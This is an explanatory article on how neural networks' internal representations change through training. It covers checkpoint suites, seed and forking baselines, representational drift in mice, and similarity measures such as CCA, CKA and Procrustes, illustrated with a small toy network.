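# How a Learning System's Internal Representations Change Through Training and Feedback, and How to Measure It

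## What a representational profile is and what can change in it

Brains and artificial neural networks respond to the world through internal activity, and much of that activity carries information about something, such as the colour of an object, the topic of a text, or whether a statement is true. Researchers call a pattern that carries such information a representation. A system has many representations at once and relies on some more than others. Learning changes both which representations it has and how much it relies on each. New representations form during training, and old ones weaken or shift. Sometimes an existing representation begins to affect what the system does. Two fields study these changes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal computations, and computational neuroscience addresses similar questions about brains.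 Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, partly because researchers can record, replace and restore every number inside one, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Layers, activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a model family of the same name. The family's 7B model has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a thousand-token prompt produces roughly 147 million numbers.

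Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a small network known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's list separately. Write h₀ for the list that encodes a token at the start, and a and m for what attention and the MLP add at each layer. After three layers the list is

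h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃),

leaving aside a rescaling step. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treat it as a channel through which the parts of the model exchange information: what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The model's next word comes from the list at the last token after the last layer, so anything it takes from earlier in the prompt has to reach that spot through attention.

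A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, often corresponds to a direction in that space. On this view an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …,

where each v is the direction of one feature (French text, say, or a polite tone) and each α is how strongly the feature is active on the input at hand. To estimate a strength, one takes a direction of length one, multiplies it with the activation entry by entry and adds up the products. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the estimates interfere with each other only a little, and a space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Whether large models really pack their features in this way is a hypothesis, if a popular one. Barez and colleagues regard features-as-directions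 as a useful approximation too, and they cite counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. They add a caution about single directions. Researchers have found one that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may represent refusal in other ways as well.

### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. K2-Horizon 7B has just under 9 billion of them. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints for its six models, covering every stage of training. Without checkpoints, an outsider sees only the finished model and has to guess how it developed.

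Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text (about 22 trillion tokens for the 7B model) and acquires most of its knowledge by doing so. Mid-training continues the same task on more carefully chosen material. Later stages change the task. The model imitates given answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and produces its own in reinforcement learning (RL). During RL, the largest K2-Horizon model acted in a sandbox, used a search engine or talked with a simulated user. A verifier then scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely.

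Many developers run SFT first and RL second. The K2 Team reversed this order for that model. They trained five RL experts for separate domains, merged them, and then used SFT to fill the remaining gaps. A comparison "before and after fine-tuning" can therefore cover quite different training steps in different models.

### The five entries of a profile

"Representational profile" is not a standard term. Here it means a record with five entries for each representation in a system:

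1. Presence: whether the system's activity carries the information at all.
2. Strength: how large the representation is when it is active, and on what share of inputs it is active.
3. Geometry: how it lies in relation to other representations, for instance whether two directions are perpendicular or overlap.
4. Location: the layer where it appears and, in a language model, the token position.
5. Reliance: how much behaviour changes when someone removes or alters it.

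Information can be present in a system without the system relying on it, but the word "representation" is used for both cases. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word into three levels. At the loosest level, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it. At the middle level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At the strictest level, the system must actually use it. The middle level matters for the presence entry because information can be present but hard to extract. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but only an elaborate decoder could extract it. Later stages of the visual system turn it into a form that can be decoded with a simple weighted sum.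 A claim that something is present is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of decoder, which is usually linear in work on neural networks.

Some researchers reserve the word "representation" for states that pass both tests. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) requires that one can reliably decode the information from a pattern and that intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. This standard is sensible for explaining a finished system but awkward for describing change, because a representation would seem new when training first brought it into use. Under the looser definition, the representation already existed, and training raised its reliance entry from zero.

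Unused representations are common enough to be worth checking for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites an experiment on human vision in which researchers could decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

The strength of a feature's representation also doesn't show how much the network relies on it. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network generalised perfectly on both, and it read both answers out of the same layer with the same kind of linear classifier. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one about 5%. Ranking features by variance explained would have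 put the hard one far down the list, though half of the network's task depended on it. The gap was partly due to the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed it.

Geometry needs its own entry because when two directions overlap, strengthening one also changes any reading taken along the other. Directions also move during training, and Barez and colleagues report that a feature's direction keeps drifting for a while after the feature's meaning has settled.

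A property can also be represented in unexpected layers. Baker and colleagues mention an image network trained only to name objects, in which an object's pose was linearly decodable from the middle layers but not from the input or output layer. A researcher who tested only the input and output layers would have recorded pose as absent.

Reliance always refers to a task. Under a criterion from the philosopher Harding, a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the definition to tasks makes it less general. The objection has some merit against a definition of representation, but a reliance entry can hardly omit the task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat following the corridors but useful once the rat wants to climb out.

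### Three sources of change

A profile can change because the weights change. Feeding the same inputs to two checkpoints and comparing the activations isolates this kind of change. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) does this with small transformers and 288 items from an artificial language. For each item, it subtracts the activation at the earlier checkpoint from the activation at the later one, which gives a list of numbers describing how training changed the representation of that item.

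A representational profile can also change with the input, even when every weight stays fixed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open language models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and in some trials placed correctly labelled examples before the text. Two examples hardly helped. With sixteen, the models' answers separated the two classes reliably better in 8 of 11 model conditions on short chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Attention had carried information from the examples to the tokens after them. A profile therefore describes a model on a particular set of inputs, and attributing a change in it to the weights requires holding those inputs constant.

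Unlike the other sources of change, the kind of training signal acts through the weights. Two runs from the same checkpoint may change the profile in different ways depending on the information the signal provides. SFT supplies the answer and makes it more probable. In RL, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, the feedback concerns how useful or correct the model's own answer was. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) asks whether RL creates new features or enhances and suppresses existing ones. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) gives an early answer. It tracked features across the checkpoints of both kinds of training and found that many of the features SFT introduced appeared early and stayed dominant, whereas RL added few features and kept changing which ones mattered most for correct answers.

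### A network with two hidden numbers

A very small network can show exactly how a change in activations differs from a change in reliance. Its inputs have a colour c and a shape s, each either +1 or −1, and all four combinations occur. Before training, its hidden activation is the pair of numbers (2c, s), which carries colour at strength 2 and shape at strength 1. The readout multiplies each number by a weight, both 1 here, and adds the results. The network's answer is the sign of the sum.

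When colour and shape agree, the answer is the same whichever one the network follows. An input where they conflict, such as c = +1, s = −1, shows which one it follows. Here the activation is (2, −1), the sum is +1, and the answer follows colour. Now suppose training changes the network in one of two ways. In case A, it changes the weights below the hidden layer so that the activation becomes (c, 2s), and the readout weights stay the same. In case B, the activation stays (2c, s) and the readout weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 3).

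| | Hidden activation | Readout weights | Sum for c = +1, s = −1 | Answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2c, s) | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = +1 | colour |
| Case A | (c, 2s) | (1, 1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | shape |
| Case B | (2c, s) | (1, 3) | 2 − 3 = −1 | shape |

In both cases the answer changes from colour to shape. In case A, this is because colour has halved and shape has doubled in the activations. In case B, the hidden layer's activations are identical to before, so a similarity score computed on that layer alone would show no change. Only the reliance entry of the profile has changed, and detecting that requires either an intervention or inspecting the readout.

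Case B happens in practice. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. A network trained on these images scored 73.8% on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. With a plain grey background, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced pictures. So it had learned the features of the birds well, but the background was overriding them in its predictions. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, a linear readout, on a small set of pictures in which the background gave no clue to the type of bird. The resulting network relied mainly on the bird, although the features beneath the readout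 had not changed.

The remedy depends on the representation already containing a useful feature. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a harder test in which a simple digit predicted the label perfectly and the alternative was to tell cars from trucks in photographs. They could not decode the difference between cars and trucks with the high accuracy they found in other tests.

In a deep network, representation and readout are harder to separate. Laubrock trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, to tell human texts from AI texts, and tested whether a probe from the base model still worked after post-training. Laubrock measured the loss in d′, a scale on which 0 means chance and the probes typically scored between about 1.3 and 3.7, depending on the kind of text. At the tokens of the text itself, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token, where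 the answer forms, it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For the text tokens, this is close to case B, in which the representation stays the same and the model's use of it changes. But the readout here consists of many layers that have their own activations, and at the last token those activations changed, as in case A. In one of the two models where Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgments layer by layer, part of it also came from the text tokens in the lower layers.

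## Setting up the comparison: checkpoints, inputs and baselines

Laubrock could distinguish the text tokens from the last token only because the study read both, at various depths, from the same texts and at both checkpoints. Researchers make such choices before they measure anything, and different choices can produce different results for the same two models. The comparison also needs a baseline. Weights keep changing at least slightly during training, so some change will appear whether or not the training in question had any effect of interest.

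### Which checkpoints to compare

Networks change fastest early in training. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of English language models from the research group EleutherAI. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) found that Pythia's MLP weights shift to a new distribution within the first few thousand of roughly 140,000 steps and settle by step 20,000. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a narrower window, between step 512 and about step 1,600, in which Pythia's readout (the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token) reorganises and broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, become decodable from it. Conjecture used one checkpoint per 1,000 steps, so only one of its checkpoints falls inside that window.

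The usual remedy is to sample densely early in training and more sparsely later. Pythia's developers saved the weights at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. Few studies need all 154 checkpoints, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27. For Olmo 3, a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same paper used steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 1,024,000, plus a cluster of checkpoints just before pretraining ends and the next stage begins. The number of tokens per step can differ between suites (it is about 2 million in Pythia), so comparisons across suites should count tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) did so, taking about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens.

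The suites are useful for different questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a long series of separate training stages, so a researcher can trace a change to one of them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds repeat runs of the smaller Pythia models. *SwaFlow* (2026) covers flow language models, which generate text from noise instead of predicting it token by token.

| Suite | Models | Saved states | Main use |
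|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | ten sizes, 14M to 12B | 154 per run | early pretraining, effects of size |
| PolyPythias | five sizes, 14M to 410M | 154 per run, nine extra runs per size | variation between runs |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | 1B to 13B in OLMo 2; 7B in Olmo 3, among others | series within pretraining and later stages | telling stages apart |
| K2-Horizon | six models | 380 in total | all stages of a recent model |
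| SwaFlow | flow language models | 386, mostly every 40 billion tokens | resuming training, with the data order public |

A checkpoint may also not match its label. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) dropped 10 of 40 checkpoints of the multilingual BLOOM models because they were byte-identical copies of one another and there was no way to tell which step was the right one. For the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, the developers ran mid-training several times with the data in different orders and merged the results, so no single series of checkpoints leads to the final model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) had to use one run to represent the whole series. Even for the 1B model, which should come from a single run, that run's last checkpoint didn't match the published weights. A researcher who plotted the series without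 knowing this might mistake the mismatch for an effect of post-training. Comparing file hashes beforehand would reveal both the duplicates and the mismatch.

### Inputs, layers and token positions

The test inputs have to stay the same at every checkpoint and should preferably be absent from the training data. If a text is in the training data, its representation may change because the model has memorised it. Laubrock used chat messages that students had written for the study and never published. The AI-written counterparts differed in length, so Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words to avoid mistaking a difference in length for a difference in authorship.

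Reading only one layer needs some justification. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that two summary measures of geometry went through the same three phases at every depth it examined, so the last layer could stand for the rest. This is a fair argument for those two measures, but it doesn't extend to single properties, which may be readable only in the middle layers, as object pose was in the image network of the previous section.

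The token position matters too. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so when a question follows a text, activations at the text's tokens can't depend on the question, but activations at the last token of the prompt can. Averaging over all tokens mixes both kinds of activation.

Comparing a base model with its chat version is also complicated by prompt format. Chat models are normally prompted with a template, which uses special tokens to mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. The *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compared the two versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, reports that the official template often breaks the base model. If only the chat model had received the template, part of the measured difference would have come from the prompt. The replication instead used a plain layout for both models, with the words "User" and "Assistant"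 before the turns, and excluded the token that opens every sequence, whose activations tend to be extremely large.

A comparison on the plain layout, without the template, can underestimate the change, because some features of the chat model may be active mainly on the template's special tokens. Earlier work that Laubrock reviews suggests that much of what chat tuning adds is found on those tokens. Running the chat model on both layouts is an easy way to measure the template's effect, since any difference between the two runs comes from the prompt alone.

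### How much differs between seeds

Suppose two checkpoints have a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Whether this is a large change depends on the noise floor, the amount of change that appears when nothing of interest differs. One way to estimate it is to repeat the training run with another random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and which examples go into each training batch.

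Van der Wal and colleagues did this 45 times, giving ten runs for each of five model sizes. They compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that all the models at first choose the same wrong default answer, so the early peak is probably an artefact. The later figure is more informative because it shows only moderate agreement on individual questions between models with the same design, the same corpus and similar accuracy. Some of the disagreement must come from guessing, since models this small get many questions wrong.

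The models' representations were more consistent across seeds than their answers. The researchers trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and the probes' scores changed similarly over training in all seeds. They also measured how far each probe's directions turned between consecutive checkpoints. The angle grew until about step 1,000, levelled off, then shrank from step 10,000 onward, ending at around 20°. It roughly followed the learning rate, the setting that scales the size of each update. So one system can have several noise floors. The floor is high for single answers and lower for how well a probe can read a property, while the floor for directions changes over the course of training.

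In two of the fifty runs, both of the 410M model, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped. The weight statistics of these two runs had diverged from those of the other runs long before that. Using either run as the only repeat would have set the noise floor far too high. Researchers need several seeds to recognise an outlier, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses Pythia's extra seeds to test whether its findings about attention hold across seeds.

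Pythia has one run per size above 410M parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the training curves of their probe measures correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes, so small models do indicate when larger ones will change. These correlations compare average curves, so they can't show whether the spread between seeds is also the same at larger sizes.

### Forked runs and neutral training

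Two models trained from different initial weights have no common coordinates. The seventeenth number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other's, so the comparison needs a similarity measure that ignores rearrangements of the coordinates. Models trained from separate seeds also differ too much to be a good baseline for fine-tuning, where both models start from the same pretrained weights. Forked runs are a better baseline. The researcher copies one checkpoint and continues training each copy, changing one factor between them. If only the order of the data differs, the distance between the copies is a noise floor for training after the fork.

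Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to ask when the outcome of training stops depending on such randomness. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. Then they mixed the two sets of final weights,

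W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂,

and measured the error of the mixed network for 30 values of α between 0 and 1. The error barrier is the highest error along this path minus the average error of the two end points. With a barrier near zero (they allowed up to 2 percentage points), the copies are linearly mode connected: one can move in a straight line from one to the other without leaving the region of good solutions.

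When Frankle and colleagues forked at initialisation, all but the smallest network failed this test, and the error of a network halfway between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies forked slightly later in training passed. ResNet-20, a small image network, began to pass when forked after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%. Copies forked later also have less time to diverge, which could alone have explained the result, so the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with full-length training after every fork and found the same pattern.

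Noise measured between early forks is therefore a poor guide to noise later in training. The percentages come from image classifiers and may not hold for language models. A low barrier also doesn't guarantee similar representations, because the test measures only error. A researcher still has to compare the forks' activations directly.

Forking a training run requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Most optimisers keep running averages of past updates, and restarting a copy without them itself disturbs training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed OLMo 2 1B from the end of pretraining with the optimiser's state intact, and later gave its treated model and its control the same post-training settings. SwaFlow's saved states include everything needed to resume, so they can be forked in the same way.

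Changing the content of the data between forks shows the effect of that content. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts and became systematically inverted on chat messages, while the probes at the text tokens hardly changed. A comparison with the starting model alone could not have shown that the 2,000 judgments were responsible, because the rest of the fine-tuning data could also have produced these results.

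When the question is about the whole dataset, the control is an equally long continuation of training on neutral data, such as additional ordinary text of the kind the model has already seen. It should also use the same learning rate, because van der Wal and colleagues' angles closely followed that setting.

Single runs are a weak point even in careful designs. He and colleagues trained small models from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order, varying only how fast the readout learned. This isolates the effect of that speed well, but they trained each version only once, so the reader can't tell how much two runs of the same version would differ after a trivial change.

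### Change without any change in performance

Neuroscientists were the first to ask why neutral training would alter a finished representation, when studying animals that had long mastered a task. In what they call representational drift, the neural activity that accompanies a stimulus or an action changes over days or weeks while performance stays the same.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed the same neurons for about a month in mice that ran a virtual maze almost without error. The mice had to turn left or right depending on whether the walls were white or black. The researchers fitted a model for each neuron that predicted its activity from the mouse's position, running and other variables. A model fitted on one day worked on neighbouring days but failed after weeks. Only about 7% of neurons kept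 a consistent relationship to these variables over the 10 to 20 days tested. Yet a decoder trained once on the whole population could still identify the trial type above chance on later days, because neurons often lost or gained a preference for one trial type but rarely reversed it.

The study compared its results with two baselines. It estimated measurement noise by comparing odd and even trials within one session, and it simulated complete reorganisation by shuffling the neurons' identities. Consistency started near the odd-even baseline and moved towards the shuffled one.

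*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) tracked over 110,000 neurons in six mice for 47 days, far more cells than earlier recordings. The correlation between activity patterns fell from 0.47 for adjacent sessions to 0.12 for the most distant ones. The change resembled a rotation of the whole population's activity, which leaves the relations between places in the maze intact.

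Some apparent drift may come from changes in input. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, had 14 people look at the same pictures repeatedly over two to four weeks, and their gaze moved to different parts of the pictures over time. The researchers then darkened the less-viewed parts of each picture and fed the altered pictures to an image network with fixed weights. The network's activations were less alike for sessions that were further apart. This shows that shifting gaze could produce drift, but not how much of the drift in real brains it explains. Peters and colleagues found that most of the drift remained after they statistically removed the effects of position, speed, acceleration and force, but they did not remove the effects of gaze. With language models, researchers can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the inputs identical.

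Researchers haven't settled whether drift is useful. Driscoll and colleagues suggested that it leaves room for new learning, and found that neurons responding to a new cue tended to be ones that had recently responded to familiar cues. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, treat it as a slow move towards simpler solutions after a task has been learned. *Stability through plasticity* models drift as random wandering and still finds that it benefits stored memories. A benefit in a model doesn't show that brains drift to gain that benefit, and Wang, de Laittre and colleagues (2026), in *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features*, see no consensus on whether drift is noise or has a function.

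In artificial networks, noise is enough. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a network that has to reproduce its input x. Its hidden activation is h = Ux and its output is Wh. For any rotation Q, replacing U with Q⁻¹U and W with WQ changes every hidden activation and leaves the output as it was:

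(WQ)(Q⁻¹U)x = WUx.

The network thus has endlessly many equally good solutions. Training on one random example at a time keeps nudging the weights. A nudge that makes the output worse meets a correction, but a nudge from one good solution towards another meets none, so these accumulate into a random walk. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution in n dimensions, the rate of the walk per training step is

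D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)),

where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of a penalty on large weights. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast.

Representations of inputs that appeared often during training drifted more slowly than those of rarer inputs, which fits observations of how mice represent smells. If larger networks behave similarly, representations of rare inputs have a higher noise floor, and averaging over all inputs would hide the difference. However, the network is linear and its learning rate never falls, so the formula can't predict how much representations drift in a language model.

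### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on medical dialogues and measures how similar its activations are before and after. The researcher also trains another copy of the original model on neutral text for just as long, and repeats the medical training with a different random seed.

| Comparison | Similarity | Shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of medical training | 0.90 | 0.10 |
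| Start and end of neutral training | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Two ends of medical training, different seeds | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Medical dialogues produced a change of 0.10 in the representations and neutral text produced a change of 0.09, so 0.01, a tenth of the total, can be attributed to the medical content. Without the other two rows, a reader could attribute the full 0.10 to it.

The third row helps to judge that remainder. If shortfalls add up like squared distances, and each run contributes a random part of the same size, unrelated to everything else, then the 0.07 between the seeds consists of two such parts of 0.035 each. Of the 0.10, 0.035 is therefore specific to the run and 0.065 would recur with another seed. Neutral training has a recurring part of 0.09 − 0.035 = 0.055, so most of the 0.065 isn't specific to medical training, and the difference is again 0.01. To find out whether this difference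 is more than chance, the researcher would need several seeds of both kinds of training, to see how much the 0.90 and the 0.91 vary from seed to seed.

Two models can also move equally far from the start in different directions, so the researcher should compare the medical and neutral models with each other. A similarity of about 0.93 would mean that changing the content had no more effect than changing the seed. A similarity of 0.85 would mean that the medical dialogues had a clear effect that the distances from the start did not show.

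## Measuring change in the overall geometry

Several formulas could have produced the similarity of 0.90 in the medical example. Each reduces two sets of activations to one number, but they differ in what counts as a change. For the same two checkpoints, one formula can give 1 and another less than 0.5, so researchers have to choose a formula that fits their question.

### The formulas

Let X be a table of activations from one checkpoint, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron (each number in the activation). Let Y be the same table from another checkpoint. The first step is to subtract each column's average from its entries in both tables. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

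Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each of two systems, then correlate the two lists of distances. Each distance belongs to a pair of inputs, so the two systems' neurons don't need to correspond. Neuroscientists can therefore use RSA to compare species, or brains with neural networks.

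Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of neurons in X and the weighted sum of neurons in Y that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations. This score stays the same under any invertible linear change, such as rotating the activations or stretching them in one direction.

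CCA has two common variants. In 2017, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, in *SVCCA*, proposed discarding the smallest directions of each table first and keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one, known as projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

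PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum found in X, xⱼ is the column of neuron j, and ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying two columns entry by entry and adding the products. The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for sums that account for more of the layer's activity.

CCA needs many inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure unaffected by invertible linear changes can't tell representations apart once they have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. For the 4,096 numbers per token in K2-Horizon 7B, a thousand prompts would be far too few. Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which in its linear form is

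CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear CKA can also be computed by listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs at each checkpoint and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is closely related to RSA. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the representations doesn't change it, but stretching them along a single direction does. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different similarity function, called a kernel, such as the RBF kernel, which can give more weight to inputs that lie close together.

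Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give its square as

min ‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where R ranges over all rotations and reflections and ‖ ‖∗ is the sum of a table's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions. Dividing ‖XᵀY‖∗ by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖ gives a similarity that is 1 for a perfect fit.

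### The toy network's scores

In case A of the toy network, training changed the hidden activation from (2c, s) to (c, 2s), where c is colour and s is shape. Over the four inputs, XᵀY has 8 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀX has 16 and 4, and YᵀY has 4 and 16. Hence

CKA = (8² + 8²) / (16² + 4²) = 128/272 = 8/17 ≈ 0.47,

Procrustes similarity = (8 + 8) / (√20 · √20) = 0.8.

Both canonical correlations are 1, because c correlates perfectly with 2c, and s with 2s. The distance between inputs that differ only in colour falls from 4 to 2, the distance between inputs that differ only in shape rises from 2 to 4, and the distance between inputs that differ in both stays at √20. The RSA correlation between the old and new distances is −0.16, or 0.5 using their ranks.

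| Measure | Unaffected by | Case A | Case B | Suits the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear change | 1 | 1 | Can linear probes still read the same information? |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.47 | 1 | Do the largest directions still dominate in the same proportions? |
| Procrustes | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.8 | 1 | Has the overall shape changed, including its smaller directions? |
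| RSA (Euclidean distance) | rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | −0.16 or 0.5 | 1 | Do a brain and a network find the same inputs alike? |

The scores for case A differ because CCA does not use the strength of a feature, while linear CKA and Procrustes similarity use it in different ways. When features are uncorrelated and keep their directions, linear CKA is the cosine between the two lists of their variances, here (4, 1) and (1, 4). Procrustes similarity is the cosine between the lists of their standard deviations, (2, 1) and (1, 2). CKA falls further than Procrustes similarity because variances are squared standard deviations, and squaring exaggerates the larger feature.

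SVCCA and PWCCA also give 1 here, but SVCCA's score depends on its variance cutoff. Colour explains 80% of the variance before training, and shape explains 80% afterwards. With a cutoff of 75% instead of 99%, SVCCA would keep only colour from the first table and only shape from the second, and its score would be 0.

The usual argument for ignoring a linear change is that the next layer's weights can undo it. In case A they don't, so the answer flips and a score of 1 is misleading. If the next layer does undo the change, a low CKA is misleading. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that linear CKA and RSA can be low for two representations that match exactly apart from unequal scaling or duplicated features.

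In case B, where only the readout changes, every score is 1 although the answers flip.

Rotations can matter too. In the linear network of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, drift rotates the hidden activations without changing the output, and both CKA and Procrustes similarity would remain at 1. If a probe or fixed readout depends on the original coordinates, the researcher should also compare the activations without first rotating them into alignment, which is possible for checkpoints from one run.

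Rotation appears to explain much of the difference between separately trained networks. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared image networks trained from different seeds and found that an unrestricted linear map aligned them only slightly better than a rotation. Only reordering the neurons worked less well but still gave substantial agreement, so even single neurons in those networks had rough counterparts.

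### How layers change over training

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer during training with the layers of the finished network. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Layers near the input reached their final form first, with some exceptions at the very top. The researchers then stopped updating the lower layers partway through training, which saved computation and seemed to reduce overfitting.

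Morcos and colleagues noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off. They picked the 100 directions that had stabilised best by the middle of training and the 100 that had stabilised least. The first group remained stable, while the second soon stopped resembling its earlier state. A plain average counts both groups equally, so the researchers introduced the weights of PWCCA. With these weights, they found that lower layers again stabilised first in recurrent language models, which read a text one token at a time. In a deeper model of this kind, the plain average gave noticeably different results.

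Comparing checkpoints only with the final one can hide the stages in between. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, computed CKA between all pairs of closely spaced checkpoints over 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In many layers, the checkpoints fell into blocks with similar representations and fairly quick transitions between blocks. They link the blocks to three phases, in which the network first learns general patterns, then memorises atypical or mislabelled images, and then continues to change after it fits all the training data.

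Part of this match is circular, because Sharon and Dar used the CKA maps to place the boundary between general learning and memorisation by hand. The start of the last phase is defined independently of the maps, as the point where training error falls below 0.001.

Their maps also show that lower layers do not always settle first. The layers of a vision transformer changed in step with each other, unlike those of ResNet-18, an image network built from small filters. Blocks were clearer with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In ResNet-18 trained with Adam, the first layer late in training was more similar to its random starting state than to its state when the network generalised best. A curve showing only similarity to the final checkpoint would not reveal this return.

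Kapoor and colleagues studied when separately trained networks come to resemble each other. Procrustes similarity between pairs of image networks nearly reached its final value after one epoch, well before accuracy levelled off. For pairs of Pythia models with 160 million weights, similarity peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, around step 4,000 to 5,000, then held or fell slightly while the models kept getting better at predicting text.

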